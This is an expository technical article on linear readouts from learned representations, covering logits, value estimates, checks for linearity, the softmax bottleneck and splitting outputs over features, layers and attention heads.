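# Linear readout from a learned representation: explaining outputs and choosing actions

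## What a linear readout is

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. In many networks the last layer leaves out the nonlinear step, so the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. This final map is the network's linear readout. People use it to explain why a network gave a particular output and to choose actions by the network's estimates of their value.

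The encoder, g, is everything up to and including the last hidden layer, and it contains all of the nonlinearity. It turns the input x into the representation h = g(x), a vector of fixed length. The readout turns h into the output, y = Wh + c, where W holds one row of weights per output and c holds the constants. For a single output, w is its row of weights, and y = w·h + c. Mathematicians would call this map affine rather than linear when c is not zero. The difference rarely matters, because the constant can be absorbed into the encoder, as Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) do in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*. This amounts to adding a hidden feature that always equals 1 and giving it the weight c.

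### A network small enough to compute by hand

The "exclusive or" function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so thresholding a weighted sum of the inputs can't compute it. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, solve the problem with two hidden units. Each applies ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

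h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

So w = (1, −2) and c = 0. (Their diagram applies one more ReLU to y. It changes none of the four outputs, and without it the readout is exactly linear.)

| x | h = g(x) | y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The encoder moves (0, 1) and (1, 0) onto the same point, after which a straight line can separate the classes. *Representation Learning*, a course page hosted by the engineering school ESIEE, makes the general point that the classifier is still linear but acts on learned coordinates instead of the original ones. The weights in the textbook example are set by hand, whereas a real network learns them in training.

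Merging the two inputs also destroys information. The output depends on x only through h, so no readout can recover what the encoder discarded. For example, it is impossible to tell from h = (1, 0) which of the two inputs was on. This loss is harmless for XOR but may not be in general. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* call a representation that discards the wrong information "worse than useless".

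### Logits and action values

What y stands for depends on the task. In regression it is the prediction itself. In a classifier, W has one row per class and the entries of y are logits, the scores that the classes have before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

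In Jurafsky and Martin's example with six classes, the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) uses classifiers of the same form and describes their predictions as based on a "linear combination of the features". A language model is also a classifier in this sense, with one class for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

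The logits are linear in h, but the probabilities are not. When there are two classes with equal logits, each has probability 0.5, and raising one logit by 1 raises that class's probability to 0.73. If that logit were already 3 higher than the other, the same increase would raise the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. Because the effect of a logit change on probability varies, Crabbé and colleagues define a classifier's output as the vector before softmax. Applying softmax to that vector recovers the probabilities, so no information is lost. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is also linear in h, because it equals the difference between their logits. In the textbook example, the fifth class's logit is 2.0 higher than the fourth's, so the fifth class is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

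A network can also estimate values. In reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions to collect reward over time, the value of a situation is the total future reward expected under a given policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. An action value is the total future reward expected from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing actions from recorded data, with medical treatment as a leading example. Its encoder takes the situation and a candidate action together, so every candidate gets its own h and its own value w·h + c. Another common layout encodes only the situation and gives W one row per action. In both cases, choosing the best action means comparing numbers that are linear in a representation.

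The situation is rarely a single observation. A patient's record grows with every visit, and in the setup of Sun and colleagues each past step adds an observation, an action and a reward to the input. (They write h for this history and b for the representation, so the letters need swapping when reading their paper.) If an observation has 10 numbers and an action has 2, the input is 64 numbers long at the fifth step and 649 at the fiftieth. W has a fixed number of columns, so the encoder has to map inputs of every length to vectors of the same length. This also makes it possible to measure how far apart two histories are, which is hard to do sensibly on raw records of different lengths.

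The simplest method is to average the vectors over time. *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns networks for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, compares several fixed summaries, including the plain average, the average with the standard deviation over time, and summaries over separate stretches of time. (In that paper, "readout" means this pooling step, not the final linear map.) A plain average can lose the order of events. If each step's vector reflects only that step, a patient who recovers and a patient who passes through the same readings in reverse end up with the same h. Summarizing separate stretches of time preserves a coarse order. Language models usually read from the vector at the last position of the text, which the earlier layers have computed from everything before it.

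### What linearity gives

If h is a sum of two parts, h = a + b, then Wh + c = Wa + Wb + c, so the output is the sum of the parts' contributions, Wa and Wb, plus the constant c. If h is a mixture Σ λᵢhᵢ of other representations, with shares λᵢ that add up to one, then the output is the same mixture Σ λᵢyᵢ of their outputs, where yᵢ = Whᵢ + c.

None of this holds for inputs. In the XOR network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), which the encoder maps to h = (1, 0), and the output is 1. Averaging their representations, (0, 0) and (2, 1), gives (1, 0.5), and the output is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, the average of the two outputs. Crabbé and colleagues start from this contrast. They want to explain a prediction as a mixture of known cases, and the shares of the mixture carry over to the output only in the space of h.

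The most direct use of a linear readout is to split an output over the hidden features, since y = c + Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ and each product wⱼhⱼ is one feature's share. For the input (1, 1) above, the shares are 2 and −2, which cancel. An output can also be split over examples, when h is a mixture of the representations of known cases or when w is a sum over the training examples. When the outputs are action values and each action has its own representation, the constant cancels and the difference in value between actions a and b is w·(hₐ − h_b). This difference can be split over features or cases in the same way as a single output.

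### Why linearity alone says little

Any function V, however complicated, is linear in some representation. The encoder can compute V itself, so that h = V(x) is a single number, and the readout can be the identity, with w = 1 and c = 0. This construction proves Sun and colleagues' statement that the function they care about "can always be decomposed" into a representation followed by a linear map. But since every function can be decomposed this way, we learn nothing about a particular function from the fact that it can. Requiring a wide h doesn't help, because one can append a thousand irrelevant features to V(x) and give them all zero weight.

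All the formulas still hold for this degenerate representation, but their explanations are worthless. The split over features assigns everything to one feature, which is the answer itself. The split over examples is more misleading because it can look like a real explanation. Suppose V is a patient's risk of death and the new patient's risk is 0.5. An equal mix of one past patient with risk 0 and another with risk 1 reproduces h exactly, whatever illnesses they had. Comparing actions would still pick the right one if V is right, but the number would be the only basis for the choice.

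A less extreme version of the problem affects ordinary networks. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that any invertible change of coordinates h′ = Ah leaves the readout's output the same for every input if the weights change to W′ = WA⁻¹. In the XOR network, replace h₁ by h₁ − 2h₂ and keep h₂. The weights become (1, 0) and the outputs don't change, but for the input (1, 1) the two features' shares go from 2 and −2 to 0 and 0. The linear form alone doesn't narrow the choice of coordinates, but the architecture does somewhat, because a layer of ReLU units could not produce the new first coordinate, which is negative for some inputs.

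The learned representation therefore matters, but training on the output does not guarantee a particular one. Sun and colleagues fit the encoder and the readout together by minimising the squared error between predicted and recorded values. An encoder that collapses h to V(x) has exactly the same error as one that keeps clinically different patients apart, provided their outputs agree. Which encoder training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and any extra penalties, and one has to examine h to find out.

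### Three claims that sound alike

When someone describes a network as linear in its features, they may mean any of these:

- The output is linear in h. This is a fact about the architecture. It holds or fails before any training and can be checked in the code.
- A linear readout of h is accurate. This is a fact about what the network and the readout have learned, and it is always relative to a target and a set of data.
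- Concepts are directions in h. This is the linear representation hypothesis, an empirical claim about how networks organise information.

An untrained network with a linear last layer already satisfies the architectural claim, even though its outputs are useless. Showing that a network represents concepts linearly is harder. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that well-known theoretical results in favour of the hypothesis start from a model that applies softmax to a linear function of its last layer. Those results cover only that layer, so they don't prove anything about earlier ones.

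Accuracy is also weaker evidence about concepts than people tend to assume. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a rich enough set of features allows an accurate linear readout of almost any reasonably smooth target, even if the features are random. They generated inputs from two hidden numbers, passed them through a network with random, untrained weights, and fitted a linear readout to recover the two numbers. The fit was almost perfect by a width of about 100 features. They also measured how much of the variation in the features the two numbers could explain linearly. For the random network, this levelled off at around 0.2. At a width of 1,024, a trained network reached 0.99 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 without it, although the readout was equally perfect in both. Networks with the same accuracy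 can therefore have quite different representations. Accuracy is still informative, because the simulation has only two underlying numbers and a random network would presumably need far more features to match a trained one on a hard task, but it can't establish what the directions in h stand for.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) compared linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to read a property from a trained network's activations, with more flexible nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probes were hardly any better at recovering places and dates. The paper concludes that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable", and the experiment directly supports the second, weaker claim.

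Lee and colleagues add a distinction between information that someone can read from a representation and information that the model uses to produce its output. The XOR network illustrates this. Its output is linear in h and correct on all four inputs, but the concept "the first input is on" is not a direction in h, because the encoder has merged (0, 1) with (1, 0). If we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), a linear probe can recover the concept perfectly from h₃. But if the readout weight on h₃ is zero, the output stays the same for every input.

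## Checking that an output is linear in the last hidden layer

Anyone with a network's code and weights can find out whether y = Wh + c holds exactly. The check goes in this order:

1. Name the exact number that needs explaining. "The prediction" is too vague, because a classifier's logit and its probability are different functions of h.
2. Go backwards through the code from that number to the first nonlinear operation you meet.
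3. Take h to be the vector that comes right after this operation.
4. Read W and c from the stored weights, multiplying together any linear steps between h and the output.
5. Recompute Wh + c on a batch of inputs, with training-only randomness such as dropout switched off.
6. Compare the result with the network's own output. Only rounding error should remain.

Many language models run in 16-bit formats that keep two or three significant digits, so it's worth redoing the last layer at higher precision before deciding that a small mismatch is real.

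An output can match a linear function of the last hidden layer on a few inputs without being linear in that layer. In Jurafsky and Martin's XOR diagram, which has a final ReLU, the output equals h₁ − 2h₂ on all four XOR inputs. But the input (2, 1), which XOR never receives, gives h = (3, 2) and h₁ − 2h₂ = −1, while the final ReLU returns 0. Step 2 detects this nonlinearity, which comparing values on the four XOR inputs would miss.

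Fitting W by regression in step 4 is also a mistake, because a good fit can hide a nonlinear part that matters. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear models to the outputs of trained networks, using the raw inputs rather than h. On medical insurance costs, the linear model explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions (R² = 0.92). Against the true costs, its R² was 0.78, the same as ordinary linear regression, while the network's was 0.87, so the 8% it missed contained the network's whole advantage over linear regression. This is roughly what to expect, because the best linear fit to a good predictor is nearly the same as the best linear fit to the data.

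### Logits, log-probabilities and capped logits

A classifier's logits and log odds (the differences between logits) are linear in h, but its probabilities are not. Its log-probabilities are not linear in h either, but they become linear when their mean over the classes is subtracted. The log-probability of class k is yₖ − log Σⱼ exp(yⱼ), and subtracting the mean removes the second term, which is nonlinear in h but the same for every class. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the log-probabilities −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting their mean gives 1, 0 and −1, which are the original logits minus their mean. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this to recover logits, up to a constant, from the log-probabilities that commercial language models usually return.

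Some models apply a nonlinear function to the logits. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, gives the last step as 30·tanh(logit/30), which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 10, 20 and 40 become 9.6, 17.5 and 26.1. The capped logits are therefore not linear in h, and neither are their differences, which are the log odds between tokens under the model's output probabilities. The raw logits are linear in h, and they rank the tokens in the same order because the cap is an increasing function. They are enough to explain which token ranked first, but explaining how much more probable it was requires taking the cap into account.

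### The final normalisation of a language model

Almost all current language models rescale the state that comes out of their last block before the final linear map, which is often called the unembedding. Write s for the state before this step. A common version, RMSNorm, divides s by its root-mean-square size:

h = s / √(ε + mean(s²))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. This step is linear, so W can include it.

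The logits are linear in h but not in s. If s = (3, 4), its root-mean-square size is 3.54, so h = (0.85, 1.13). Doubling s to (6, 8) also doubles the divisor, so h changes only through the effect of ε, by about three parts in ten million when ε is 0.00001. The logits therefore barely change, but if they were linear in s, they would have doubled (leaving aside any constant).

The divisor also makes a logit depend on features whose weight for that logit is zero. Suppose the weights are w = (0, 1). At s = (3, 4) the logit is 1.13, and raising the first coordinate of s to 6 lowers it to 0.78. Any method that splits a logit over the model's components has to account for this, because the components' outputs add up to s, not h.

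As Finlayson and colleagues explain, normalisation puts every h on a sphere, keeping only the direction of s. Applying Wh + c to the average of two different representations still gives the average of their outputs, but the averaged vector lies inside the sphere, so (again ignoring ε) no text can produce it.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied how copying part of a language model's state from one input into another changes a log-odds score. They call s the "readout". In tasks with two fixed answers and no cap on the logits, they found that the gradient of the score with respect to s points in almost exactly the same direction for all pairs of inputs. So the score changes fastest along a nearly fixed direction in s, but the slope along that direction still depends on the size of s, which a single W can't reproduce.

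### Value estimates

Some networks that estimate action values have a linear last layer, so their outputs are linear in the last hidden layer. Others predict a distribution over future reward and output its mean. Whether that mean is linear in the last hidden layer depends on how the network represents the distribution.

One design fixes a set of possible returns and uses a softmax to give each a probability. Suppose the possible returns are 0 and 10, and u is the logit for 10 minus the logit for 0. The mean is 5 at u = 0, 7.3 at u = 1 and 8.8 at u = 2. The mean is not linear in h, because u is linear in h and equal steps in u add unequal amounts to the mean. With three or more possible returns, the mean is in general not even an increasing function of any linear score, so no choice of weights is guaranteed to rank the actions as the network does.

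Another design outputs K quantiles of the return, each by its own linear map, qᵢ = wᵢ·h + cᵢ. The mean is the average of the qᵢ, so it is linear in h, and its weights are the average of the wᵢ. Sorting the quantiles afterwards doesn't change their average. But if the network keeps them in order by adding up positive increments, each produced by a nonlinear function, the mean is not linear in h.

Many agents train two value networks, or critics, and use the lower of the two estimates to guard against overestimation. The minimum is not linear even when both critics are. If one critic gives h and the other gives 2 − h, the minimum is 0 at h = 0, 1 at h = 1 and 0 at h = 2. The average of two linear critics is linear in the joined feature vector (h₁, h₂), with all the weights and constants halved. For a single input, we can still explain the minimum by noting which critic was lower and using its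 weights. Comparing two actions is more awkward when different critics are lower for each, because the difference is then w₁·h₁(a) − w₂·h₂(b) + c₁ − c₂, and the constants no longer cancel.

### Pooling over time

When the input is a sequence, h may be the vector at the last position, the final state of a recurrent network (which reads the sequence one step at a time and updates a running state), or the mean of the vectors at all steps. In each case, the output is linear in h if a linear layer follows. For this reason, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) make the pooling step part of the encoder in *Two Speeds of Learning*.

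The mean allows a further split. If h is the average of the vectors v₁ to v_T, then

w·h + c = (1/T) Σₜ w·vₜ + c

and every position has its own share of the output. With last-position pooling or an ordinary recurrent network, the earlier steps reach h through nonlinear layers, so there is no such split. It is easy to read too much into the shares, though. In a transformer, vₜ can contain information from many other steps, so its share belongs to that vector and not to whatever happened at time t.

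The order of normalising and averaging also matters. If the network normalises each step's vector and then averages them, the output still splits into one contribution per step. If it averages first, h has to be the vector after normalisation, and every step affects the divisor that all the contributions share. If the network averages the steps' probabilities instead of their vectors, the output fails the check because it isn't linear in h.

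### What to do when the check fails

If an output is not linear in h, the easiest fix is to take h from a later point in the network or to explain a different output. In a language model, we can take h after the final normalisation. If the logits are capped, we can explain the logits before the cap. If there are two critics, we can join their features into a single h. Moving h later eventually makes any output linear in it, but each move brings h closer to the degenerate case in which h is the output itself.

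Another option is to freeze the encoder and fit a new linear head to its features. The output is then linear by construction, but it comes from a new model. To explain the old network, one would fit the head to that network's outputs and report how often the two agree on held-out inputs. To predict well, one would fit it to the true targets. Eshbaugh's example shows that success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

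The most elaborate option is a linear map that holds for only one input. A network built from ReLU layers without constants is piecewise linear. Within a region of similar inputs, the same units stay on and the whole network is equivalent to one matrix. Language models lack this property, but *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows that each of their nonlinear operations can be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden computes these matrices for one text, holds them fixed, and multiplies them through the network to get one matrix per input token. Together, the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. For an eight-token text, this took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B.

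The match is exact at that text, but Golden reports that it fails even for nearby inputs. The activation function Swish, x·sigmoid(x), is a simple example. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it there gives the map 0.88x, which returns the correct value, 1.76. At x = 3 the frozen map gives 2.64, while the true value is 2.86. The slope is wrong even at x = 2, where it is 1.09 for Swish and 0.88 for the frozen map. So we can't use the frozen map to predict how the output would respond to a small change.

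The exact match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many different matrices turn one input into the same output. Which matrix we get depends on which terms we freeze. For example, Golden freezes the attention weights and keeps the values they multiply. The resulting map is a valid description of the computation for one input, but it can't replace a W that holds for every input.

### When a linear readout is accurate

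A linear readout works well only if the encoder maps the inputs to h so that the target is close to a linear function of h.

Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, call this target linearity and define it as the R² of a linear regression from a layer's features to the target:

T = 1 − ‖Y − Ŷ‖² / ‖Y − Ȳ‖²

Y is the list of targets, Ŷ the regression's predictions and Ȳ the mean of the targets. For classification, each target is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere.

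In a network with four layers of 256 units, trained on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), target linearity rose during training and was higher in later layers. By the end of training, target linearity at the last layer was above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15 on CIFAR-100, even though training accuracy was over 90% on both. Both trends can also be derived mathematically, but the derivation relies on first-order approximations and, for the trend across layers, on an unproven conjecture about how weights relate to gradients.

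Features with an R² of 0.15 can support 90% accuracy because a classifier only needs the correct class to score highest. If a regression gives the correct class 0.2 and every other class less, it makes no mistakes, even though its squared error is large. Target linearity is therefore a stricter requirement than accuracy. In these experiments it was associated with performance on new images, where accuracy was about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100.

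Cha and colleagues then replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. When half the labels were random, last-layer target linearity fell from 0.45 to 0.3 and test accuracy from 0.5 to 0.2. They take this as further evidence that the measure may track generalisation. That seems plausible, but training accuracy also fell, from 0.85 to 0.75, so linearity may have fallen partly because the network fitted its training labels less well.

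They also compute the measure on training data, which is a more practical problem. In another of their experiments, a network with 1,024 features and 1,000 training examples had near-perfect target linearity from the start. A regression with more features than examples can fit almost any target, so we learn very little about the encoder from this result. Anyone using target linearity to judge a representation should compute it on held-out data.

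The last layer is not always the best place for a refitted head. Before the language model BERT was trained to label parts of speech, target linearity for that task peaked at the third layer and then declined slightly. After one pass of training on the task, it increased almost steadily towards the last layer. So several layers are worth trying when the encoder was trained on a different task.

#### Encoder and readout learn at different speeds

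A poor output can come from a poor representation or from poor weights on a good one. Chou and colleagues separate these two causes during grokking, where a network fits its training data early but gets test data right only much later. One of their measures, the critical dimension, is roughly the smallest number of dimensions that gives an even chance of separating the classes linearly after a random projection of the representations. A lower critical dimension means the classes are easier to separate. They also compare the network's accuracy with that of a linear probe newly trained on the same h.

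The networks were trained on modular addition, composition of permutations and the parity of 3 hidden bits out of 40. Roughly 20% to 80% of the fall in critical dimension on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy rose sharply. This contradicts an earlier account in which the encoder stays almost fixed until grokking begins. Over the same period, the updates to the readout favoured the training examples, a bias that was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. The proposed explanation is that the readout fits the training set before the encoder has features that generalise. The evidence varies by task and is weak where only about 5% of the fall on test data came early.

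Comparing a fresh probe with the network's own readout is useful outside grokking too. In an experiment with deliberately wrong training labels, the probe predicted the correct labels more accurately than the readout did, on both the training and the test images. The encoder's output contained useful information that W wasn't using, so refitting the head helps here. In a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, the probe's accuracy fell early in training, so the representation was getting worse. The training setup had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used 1,000 of the 60,000 images. With standard training, both the decline and the grokking disappeared.

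### The limit on what d features can express

Even with an ideal encoder, a linear readout can't produce every set of outputs. Suppose h has d features and there are V classes. Every logit vector is Wh + c, so all of them lie in a space of at most d dimensions, shifted by c. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, which allows at most one more dimension. When V is much larger than d, the readout can't produce most combinations of probabilities.

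Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, named this limit and stated it precisely. They used a matrix A of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of A is the number of linearly independent rows. A model without constants has logits of rank at most d, so if d < rank(A) − 1, it must get at least one context wrong, however powerful its encoder is. At the time, d was usually a few hundred and vocabularies could have around 100,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues suspected that the rank of A for natural language is very high, but nobody can observe A directly.

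Their remedy computes several softmax distributions from different vectors and averages the probabilities. On a standard text benchmark, this lowered perplexity, an error measure, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. However, the resulting log odds are no longer linear in any one of those vectors. Averaging the vectors before softmax would keep the output linear, but it would also keep the rank limit. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) keeps the linear scores but replaces softmax with another function, so differences between scores are no longer log odds.

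The limit is less severe than the dimension count suggests. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, for any vocabulary size, two features are enough to rank the correct token first and give it the right probability. The simplest case is when one token should get nearly all the probability. If the tokens' weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and h points at the desired token, that token has the highest logit, and making h longer widens the gap. But with 50,000 tokens, neighbours on the circle are so close that a gap of 5 requires an h about 630 million units long, so the existence of a solution does not mean that a model can learn it.

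A readout needs more features to spread probability over several tokens. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider distributions that are uniform over k tokens and zero elsewhere. With a perfect encoder, 2k features are necessary and sufficient to represent all of these distributions. This agrees with Godey and Artzi's result at k = 1, and it means that 4,096 features would cover every set of up to 2,048 tokens. If the encoder is slightly inaccurate, the required number of features is multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of V/k.

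It is less clear how much this limit hurts real models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that new heads of limited rank, trained on frozen language-model features, performed noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. Large models should therefore have more dimensions than they need. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a matrix within the rank limit could fit the observed next-token frequencies well, and that the transformer fit them less well. But any matrix with at most d rows satisfies the limit automatically, so the number of contexts in the sample matters a lot, and the paper leaves open whether the result would hold for a larger sample.

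Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm is to training. The error signal has V components at the logits but only d after it passes back through W. In several model families, 95–99% of its norm lay in directions that W discards. Norms combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the surviving part still has about 14–31% of the original norm, not 1–5%. They then trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the head, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times faster. Rank 32 is far below anything used in practice, but going from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average benchmark score slightly, by 0.55 points. I find this controlled comparison more convincing than the norm figures, which don't show on their own that the lost signal would have been useful. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a paper from October 2026, treats both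 effects as limits of the standard head.

People who can't see the weights can also use the rank limit to check for linearity. They can collect logit vectors for many more inputs than there are hidden features and compute the singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. If the output is linear in d features, the values should drop sharply after about the d-th. In a toy model with 64 features, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports a drop of fourteen orders of magnitude at exactly that point. LayerNorm, a normalisation that also subtracts the mean, removes one further dimension. A cap on the logits, like Gemma 2's, would blur the drop unless they inverted the cap first. The method recovers h only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so it can confirm that the output is linear in some d features, but not which ones the network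 uses.

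## Splitting an output over the hidden features

An output that passes the check equals the constant c plus a term wᵢhᵢ, called the feature contribution, for each hidden feature. With w = (2, 1), h = (1, 2) and c = 0, each feature contributes 2 and the output is 4.

This tells us what the output consists of. To explain why the output is higher or lower than usual, we should subtract each feature's mean and use wᵢ(hᵢ − h̄ᵢ). These terms add up to the difference between this output and the average output, and the constant cancels. Suppose the mean representation in the example is (1, 0), so the average output is 2. The first feature is at its mean, so the second explains the whole difference. The result depends on which inputs we average over. A patient's age may explain much of why their risk score is higher than the average for all patients, but it can't explain why the score is higher than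 the average for patients of the same age.

For a classifier, the question is usually why class a scored higher than class b. Each feature contributes its term in (wₐ − w_b)·h to the difference between their logits. If the weights above belong to class a and class b has weights (2, −1), b's logit is 0 and the terms are 0 and 4. The first feature adds 2 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A term t multiplies the odds of a against b by eᵗ, so a term of 0.7 roughly doubles them.

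A contribution is also the amount by which the output would fall if we set the feature to zero, or to its mean, and left the other features alone. Such a change can be unrealistic, because if two features always rise together, no input produces an h in which only one of them has changed.

Several general attribution methods reduce to these formulas in the last layer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) describes two that work for any hidden unit. One multiplies the unit's distance from a baseline by the gradient of the output with respect to the unit. The other, integrated gradients, multiplies that distance by the average gradient along a path from the baseline. At a linear readout the gradient is wᵢ everywhere, so both give wᵢ(hᵢ − baseline). Earlier in the network they can differ. For example, y = ReLU(h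 − 1) rises from 0 at a baseline of h = 0 to 2 at h = 3. The first method gives 3 × 1 = 3, while integrated gradients gives 3 × 2/3 = 2, which matches the change in output.

### The split depends on the coordinates

As in the XOR network, changing coordinates can change the split without changing any output. With w = (2, 1) and h = (1, 2), as before, the output of 4 splits into 2 and 2. If we instead describe the representation by h′ = (h₁ + h₂, h₂) = (3, 2), with weights (2, −1), the output is still 4 but splits into 6 and −2.

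The second feature has the same value in both versions, but its contribution changes from 2 to −2 because a weight measures the effect of raising one coordinate while the others stay fixed. Raising h₂ by 1 with h₁ fixed adds 1 to the output. Raising h₂ by 1 with h₁ + h₂ fixed also lowers h₁ by 1, so the output changes by 1 − 2 = −1. The contributions still differ after subtracting the mean from each feature. Relative to the mean (1, 0), they are 0 and 2 in the old coordinates and 4 and −2 in the new ones.

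So we need a reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and the architecture sometimes provides one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to line up with the coordinates. We can still rescale a ReLU layer's units by positive factors, but this is harmless because doubling a feature halves its weight and leaves its contribution the same. This is also a reason to compare contributions instead of weights.

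Elhage and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to split a logit over the stream's individual coordinates.

Another option is to look for coordinates in which only a few features are active at a time. Most rotations would turn such a sparse vector into one with many non-zero entries, so sparsity rules out most alternatives. A sparse autoencoder applies this idea with a learned dictionary of vectors f₁, f₂, …, usually many more than h has dimensions. It approximates h by ĥ = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ + b, where only a few of the strengths zⱼ are non-zero. Substituting this into the readout gives

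w·h = Σⱼ zⱼ(w·fⱼ) + w·b + w·(h − ĥ)

The contribution of dictionary feature j is zⱼ(w·fⱼ), and the last term is the part of the output that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Leaving it out makes the split look more complete than it is. Sparsity is also a criterion we impose rather than one taken from the network, and two dictionaries may split the same output differently.

### Changes of h that leave the output unchanged

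If h moves from (1, 2) to (2, 0), the output with weights (2, 1) stays at 4, although the contributions go from 2 and 2 to 4 and 0. The change (1, −2) lies in the null space of the readout, which contains every direction u with Wu = 0. With d features and one output, the null space has d − 1 dimensions (unless all the weights are zero). With 512 features and 10 classes, it has at least 502. So h can change a lot without changing the output. A classifier's probabilities also stay the same when h moves in a direction that raises all the logits equally.

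A language model has many more tokens than features, so its W need not have an exact null space. But *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 has something close to one. Its W maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and the singular values fall sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have hardly any direct effect on the logits. Some neurons with large output weights write almost exclusively to these directions. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), such directions account for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm.

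These neurons, known as entropy or confidence neurons, can still change the output through the final normalisation, because lengthening the state s shrinks every other contribution. If the divisor grows by 20%, a log-odds score of 3 falls to 2.5 and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.92. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes these neurons as changing the output's entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) while hardly changing the ranking of tokens.

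Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation by removing the normalisation. They replaced the divisors in GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to recover their performance. Then they replaced the activations of three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This increased the prediction error of the original model but had no effect on the version without normalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it.

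### Splitting a logit over layers and heads

The final state of a transformer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs (the feed-forward networks that follow the attention layers). A logit can therefore be split over these components, a procedure called direct logit attribution:

1. Run the model on the text and save every component's output cₖ at the position of interest, so that s = Σₖ cₖ.
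2. Save the divisor r that the final normalisation uses for this s.
3. Fold the gain and any subtraction of the mean into w.
4. Treat r as a constant and compute w·cₖ/r for each component.

The features' contributions add up exactly to the logit, apart from any constant. They don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, since rotating w and cₖ together leaves their dot product unchanged. For a contrast between two tokens, wₐ − w_b replaces w.

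*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses this split to study small transformers that classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. Across 50 models, the average absolute contribution of the layer 1 MLP was 3.2 times that of the layer 0 MLP and 7.5 times that of a single attention head. Together, the heads accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits, so looking only at attention would have missed most of the computation.

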